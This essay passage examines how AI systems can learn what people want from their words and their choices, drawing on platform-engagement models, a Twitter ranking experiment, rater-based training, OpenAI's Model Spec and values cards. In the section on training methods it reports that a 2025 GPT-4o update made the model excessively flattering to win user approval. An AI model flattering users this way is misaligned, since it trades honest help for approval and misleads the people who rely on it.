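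The user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and she looks at items, such as videos, one after another. Each item appeals to her impulsive side with probability *p*, and if it does, she moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item, her reflective side is still interested with probability *q*. While it is, each item is worth *v* to her on average. She could spend the time an item takes on something else, which would be worth *W* to her.

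A visit therefore has two phases. Her reflective side stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. Then she has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to appeal to her impulsive side. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*. Adding the two phases together gives

length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit of visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

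If the benefit is negative, her reflective side keeps her off the platform. The table uses invented values of *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | .90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to stop watching | .90 | .50 | 11 | 4 |
| Harder still | .90 | .80 | 14 | 1 |
| As hard as she will tolerate | .90 | .833 | 15 | 0 |
| Beyond that | .90 | .85 | None | None |
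| Interesting for longer | .933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The platform can observe how many items the user watches but not how much she benefits. Two rows show visits of 15 items, one worthless to her and the other better than where she started, and the platform can't tell them apart by length. If it keeps making its content harder to stop watching, her use rises steadily until she suddenly quits.

Content that appeals to impulse may also be better content, so it isn't always bad for people. Suppose *v* rises by as much as *p* does, so *v* = 1.5 + *p*. The user then benefits most, by about 9.7, when *p* is .68 and a visit lasts about 12 items. A platform that maximised use would raise *p* to .93, and she would then watch twice as many items and gain nothing.

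The model is theoretical, so it can't show how often real platforms make this mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective side represents what the person really wants. That seems right for someone who regrets her evenings online, but less so for someone who enjoys them and thinks she ought to feel guilty.

The model may also be too optimistic, because many people open an app as automatically as they watch the next video. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to visit, so the user never expects to be worse off than if the platform didn't exist.

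The model is an argument against relying on people's moment-to-moment choices, but not against relying on other choices, such as quitting the platform. If the smoker buys nicotine patches, her shopping records give her agent evidence that she wants to stop, even if she never says so.

### An experiment on Twitter

Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted which posts a person would reply to, share or linger over, and showed those first. In the company's own experiments, this made people spend more time on the site than showing the latest posts first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether the algorithm also showed people what they said they wanted.

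In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

Participants rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the recent ones, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 overall and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side (by 0.24). They also left participants feeling worse about the other side. All the participants had chosen whom to follow, so their choice of accounts can't explain the differences.

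Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to simulate a different ranking, made up of the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the other side. They were also less hostile towards the reader's own side, and about as hostile towards the other side. A feed based on what people say they want to see may therefore show them less from those who disagree with them.

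The simulation doesn't show that people would be happier with such a ranking. Milli and colleagues built the ranking from participants' stated preferences, so it was bound to match them. Participants rated tweets one by one in a survey, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy an angry tweet about a politician they despise. There were also only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm. With a larger selection, people might have wanted to see polite tweets from their opponents.

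Milli and colleagues tried another version that ranked tweets without hostility towards the other side first when a participant had rated tweets equally. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing people more from their own side. It did so by applying the researchers' view that political hostility is bad, a standard that came from neither the participants' clicks nor their ratings.

### What words add

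People can say that they regret a choice, which provides some evidence about mistakes that the choice itself doesn't. A smoker buys the same cigarettes whether she is content or desperate to stop, but she probably talks about them differently. People can also describe ideals that they have never lived up to and may want help with.

Reasons are useful because they apply to new situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. If a customer stops using a shop, an agent can't tell from that alone whether she objects to its prices or to how it treats its staff. If she tells the agent she objects to how the staff are treated, it can avoid other shops known for treating staff badly, including ones she has never heard of.

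People can also state preferences about situations they have never faced and may face only once. For example, nobody has a record of past choices about how doctors should treat them if they lose the ability to speak, so an instruction written in advance may be the only direct evidence of what they want.

People mean different things by words like "equality", and they write with an audience in mind. A system trained on large amounts of text also learns mostly from people who write a lot. Suppose a tenth of the population writes 80% of all posts. If 60% of these heavy writers hold some view but only 30% of everyone else does, then 33% of the population holds it. If people on both sides mention the subject equally often, the view will appear in 54% of the posts about it (.8 × 60% + .2 × 30%). A minority opinion would look like a majority one, even if everyone wrote honestly. Developers can correct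 for this only if they know who wrote what and how people who post less differ from those who post more.

### Where current training methods fit

Critics of current training methods disagree on whether preference comparisons are statements or choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the raters' judgements stated preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the economic theory of revealed preference.

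Each description is partly right, because raters choose between answers but seldom have to live with them. A rater can prefer a strict and confident diet plan knowing she will never have to follow it. Preference comparisons therefore lack the main advantage of choices, which is that the chooser bears the consequences.

Developers typically turn the comparisons into scores with the same formula that describes the smoker. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and *β* is 1, A's score is 1 higher than B's. Developers then train the model to produce answers with high scores. If raters systematically favour answers for a bad reason, such as a confident tone, the formula treats that tone as something they value.

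Raters also answer a narrower question than "What do you value?", such as which answer better follows the user's instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such judgements are about whether something is good of its kind, and are unlikely to be a good guide outside the context in which people made them. An excellent set of instructions for crash dieting can still be bad for the person who asked for it. In a 2022 paper that Smart and colleagues quote, OpenAI researchers acknowledged that their method aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, rather than with "human values" more broadly.

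Users who rate answers in their own conversations have more at stake than hired raters do, but they usually rate them before they know how the advice turned out. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI's written principles discouraged flattery, but the update added a training signal based on user feedback. People who would agree that a chatbot shouldn't flatter them may still give a good rating to one that does.

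A company's written principles are statements with an audience of customers, journalists and regulators. Developers can check whether the public agrees with them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people around the world about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with OpenAI's principles, and the company changed some of the principles where they didn't. Consulting the public makes the principles less dependent on a few employees' opinions. But the survey compares statements with other statements, so it can't show what people would want after living with a model that followed the principles.

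### OpenAI's revised principles

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the principles it sets for its models, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values, not only interpret their specific instructions, because instructions don't cover every situation. OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, and the model's job is to serve those values within limits that OpenAI sets.

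An AI can use other evidence to supplement a person's instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec explains how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what someone wants. So the smoker's agent could consider that she talked about quitting last week, even if today's shopping list includes cigarettes.

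Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that deals most directly with such conflicts, in which OpenAI rejects both following instructions only literally and optimising for a user's immediate approval. OpenAI also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants would undermine that person's control over their own life. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point out that risk and help her think, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made.

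This sensibly separates prediction from guidance. Even if the agent could predict with 95% accuracy that the smoker will regret her purchase, the decision would still be hers. The agent's main difficulty is judging when to speak up. If it mentions lung cancer every time she orders cigarettes, it is pressuring her, but if it never does, it is just following instructions literally.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several considerations support at once, so they don't teach a model what to do when a case is difficult. The smoker could easily create a difficult case by telling her agent in January never to buy cigarettes, whatever she says later, and then ordering a packet in March. Following the later instruction is simple and respects her right to change her mind, but it also means she can undo a calm decision because of a craving.

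The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think both words and choices are the wrong target if developers treat them as measurements of fixed preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons when they have to decide. A person first judges the options by separate standards, such as whether they are honest or healthy. She then weighs these judgements against each other, if she can, and acts on the result.

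Sometimes a person can't rank her options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may not prefer either option, and may not consider them equally good. A single score for each option can't represent this, because either one score is higher or the two are equal. Preferences also change as people learn and reflect, so an assistant that works with somebody for twenty years can't simply match the preferences she had at the start.

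"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" accepts that learning a score from people's preferences works for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, it proposes aligning the system with the standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. People judge many human professionals this way. A good pharmacist follows the standards of her profession rather than handing over whatever a customer asks for or working out the customer's deepest desires. Those standards leave many decisions to the customer.

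The strongest objection to this proposal is that somebody still has to decide what a good assistant does, and they will have to rely on the same evidence of what people say and do. Negotiators can be vague or play to an audience, and some people will have more time to take part than others. Even a widely accepted standard may leave hard cases open. Most people would agree that a good assistant respects its user's choices and cares about her health, but that doesn't settle whether it should order the cigarettes. The proposal's advantage is that people can openly discuss a standard and give reasons for it before a system acts on it, which is much harder to do with a score learned from thousands of comparisons.

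Smart and colleagues read 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. They also found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 9% used principles, and 91% didn't refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow. They argue that this commits researchers to an economic picture of people as individuals who maximise something, and recommend drawing on anthropology, philosophy and psychology, including Schwartz's work.

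The percentages are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues collected the papers by starting with four influential ones and finding work that cites them. One of the four is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, so the sample was likely to include a lot of research on preferences. The sample also stops at 2024.

The readers often disagreed with each other too. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but two people who each answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers would agree 67% of the time (.79² + .21²). They did better on whether a paper used preferences or principles, agreeing 86% of the time, compared with about 69% expected by chance.

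A more basic objection is that researchers can make progress on something without defining it. Doctors treated pain for centuries without an agreed theory of it. Smart and colleagues only briefly outline alternative theories of value, and a developer who accepted their criticism would still need a way to train a model. But their point about definitions matters in practice, because a company that advertises a "value-aligned" model may have shown only that hired raters liked its answers.

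### Asking about concrete cases

Another approach still relies on what people say but tries to get better statements from them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking people which values they would want to guide a decision in a specific situation, then writing each value up as a short description called a values card. People then compare two cards for the same situation and say which value is wiser. Their answers form a network called a moral graph, in which each link records that people consider one value wiser than another in a given situation.

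If someone asks a chatbot for help quitting smoking, for example, one card might describe giving them clear medical facts, and another helping them find their own reasons to quit. People could judge the second wiser for someone who already knows the facts. The model would then have guidance for that situation, instead of working out what "care" or "honesty" requires.

Tying values to situations makes them somewhat less vague, and should make the statements more consistent with the behavior they are supposed to guide. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed the cards and said they left with a better idea of what was important to them.

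That last result may mean that the process helped people discover what they already cared about, or that it gave them an attractive description they were happy to adopt. Most people would probably like to read that they value helping others find their own way. To find out whether people live by the values on the cards, researchers would have to compare the cards with what people do. Klingefjord and colleagues might reply that this is the wrong test, because the graph is supposed to record what people consider wise, not what they usually do. If so, the harder question is why a judgement of wisdom should carry more weight when many people share it, since large majorities have been wrong about moral questions before.

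### Using both and asking when they conflict

Researchers have proposed several ways for developers to combine what people say with what they choose. Milli and colleagues describe their earlier method, which counts passive engagement only to the extent that it is consistent with people's stated preferences and helps to predict them. They also mention a system by Agarwal and co-authors that uses data on when people return to a platform, because returning may reflect a more considered judgement than watching one more video. That fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which a person's reflective side decides whether to visit. But returning can also be a sign of addiction, as it is when smokers go back to cigarettes every day.

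When what a person says conflicts with what they usually choose, an AI system can ask them what they want. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. If her past bookings show that she has never accepted a layover of more than three hours, the agent has a good reason to check with her before buying.

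Asking all the time would make an agent useless, so it needs a rule for when to ask. Let *π* be the chance that the agent's best guess is right, *a* the chance that the person's answer is right, and *L* the loss from doing the wrong thing. Without asking, the expected loss is (1 − *π*)*L*. After asking, it is (1 − *a*)*L*. A question is therefore worth

(*a* − *π*)*L*

and the agent should ask if this is more than the nuisance of the interruption. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the traveller would accept the layover, a wrong ticket would cost her $600, and she is certain to know the answer. The question is then worth $180. If the agent is equally unsure which of two brands of lentils she likes, and a mistake would cost her 50 cents, the question is worth 15 cents and the agent should just buy one.

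The formula also shows that asking helps only if the answer, which is one more statement, is more reliable than the agent's guess. The traveller knows whether she can stand a night in an airport. But the smoker's answer may depend on when she last had a cigarette, and no fact about her determines whether her answer on Sunday morning or on Friday night is right. Before estimating *a* for her, the agent would have to decide which of her moods should count.

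She could make that decision for the agent in advance, for example by telling it on Sunday morning to wait 24 hours before carrying out any order for cigarettes. Because this instruction has consequences for her, it is a choice as well as a statement, and it is better evidence of what she wants than her shopping records or her talk of quitting. But if she can cancel the delay immediately, it will do little against a craving, and if she can't, the agent will sometimes have to refuse an adult something she has clearly asked for.
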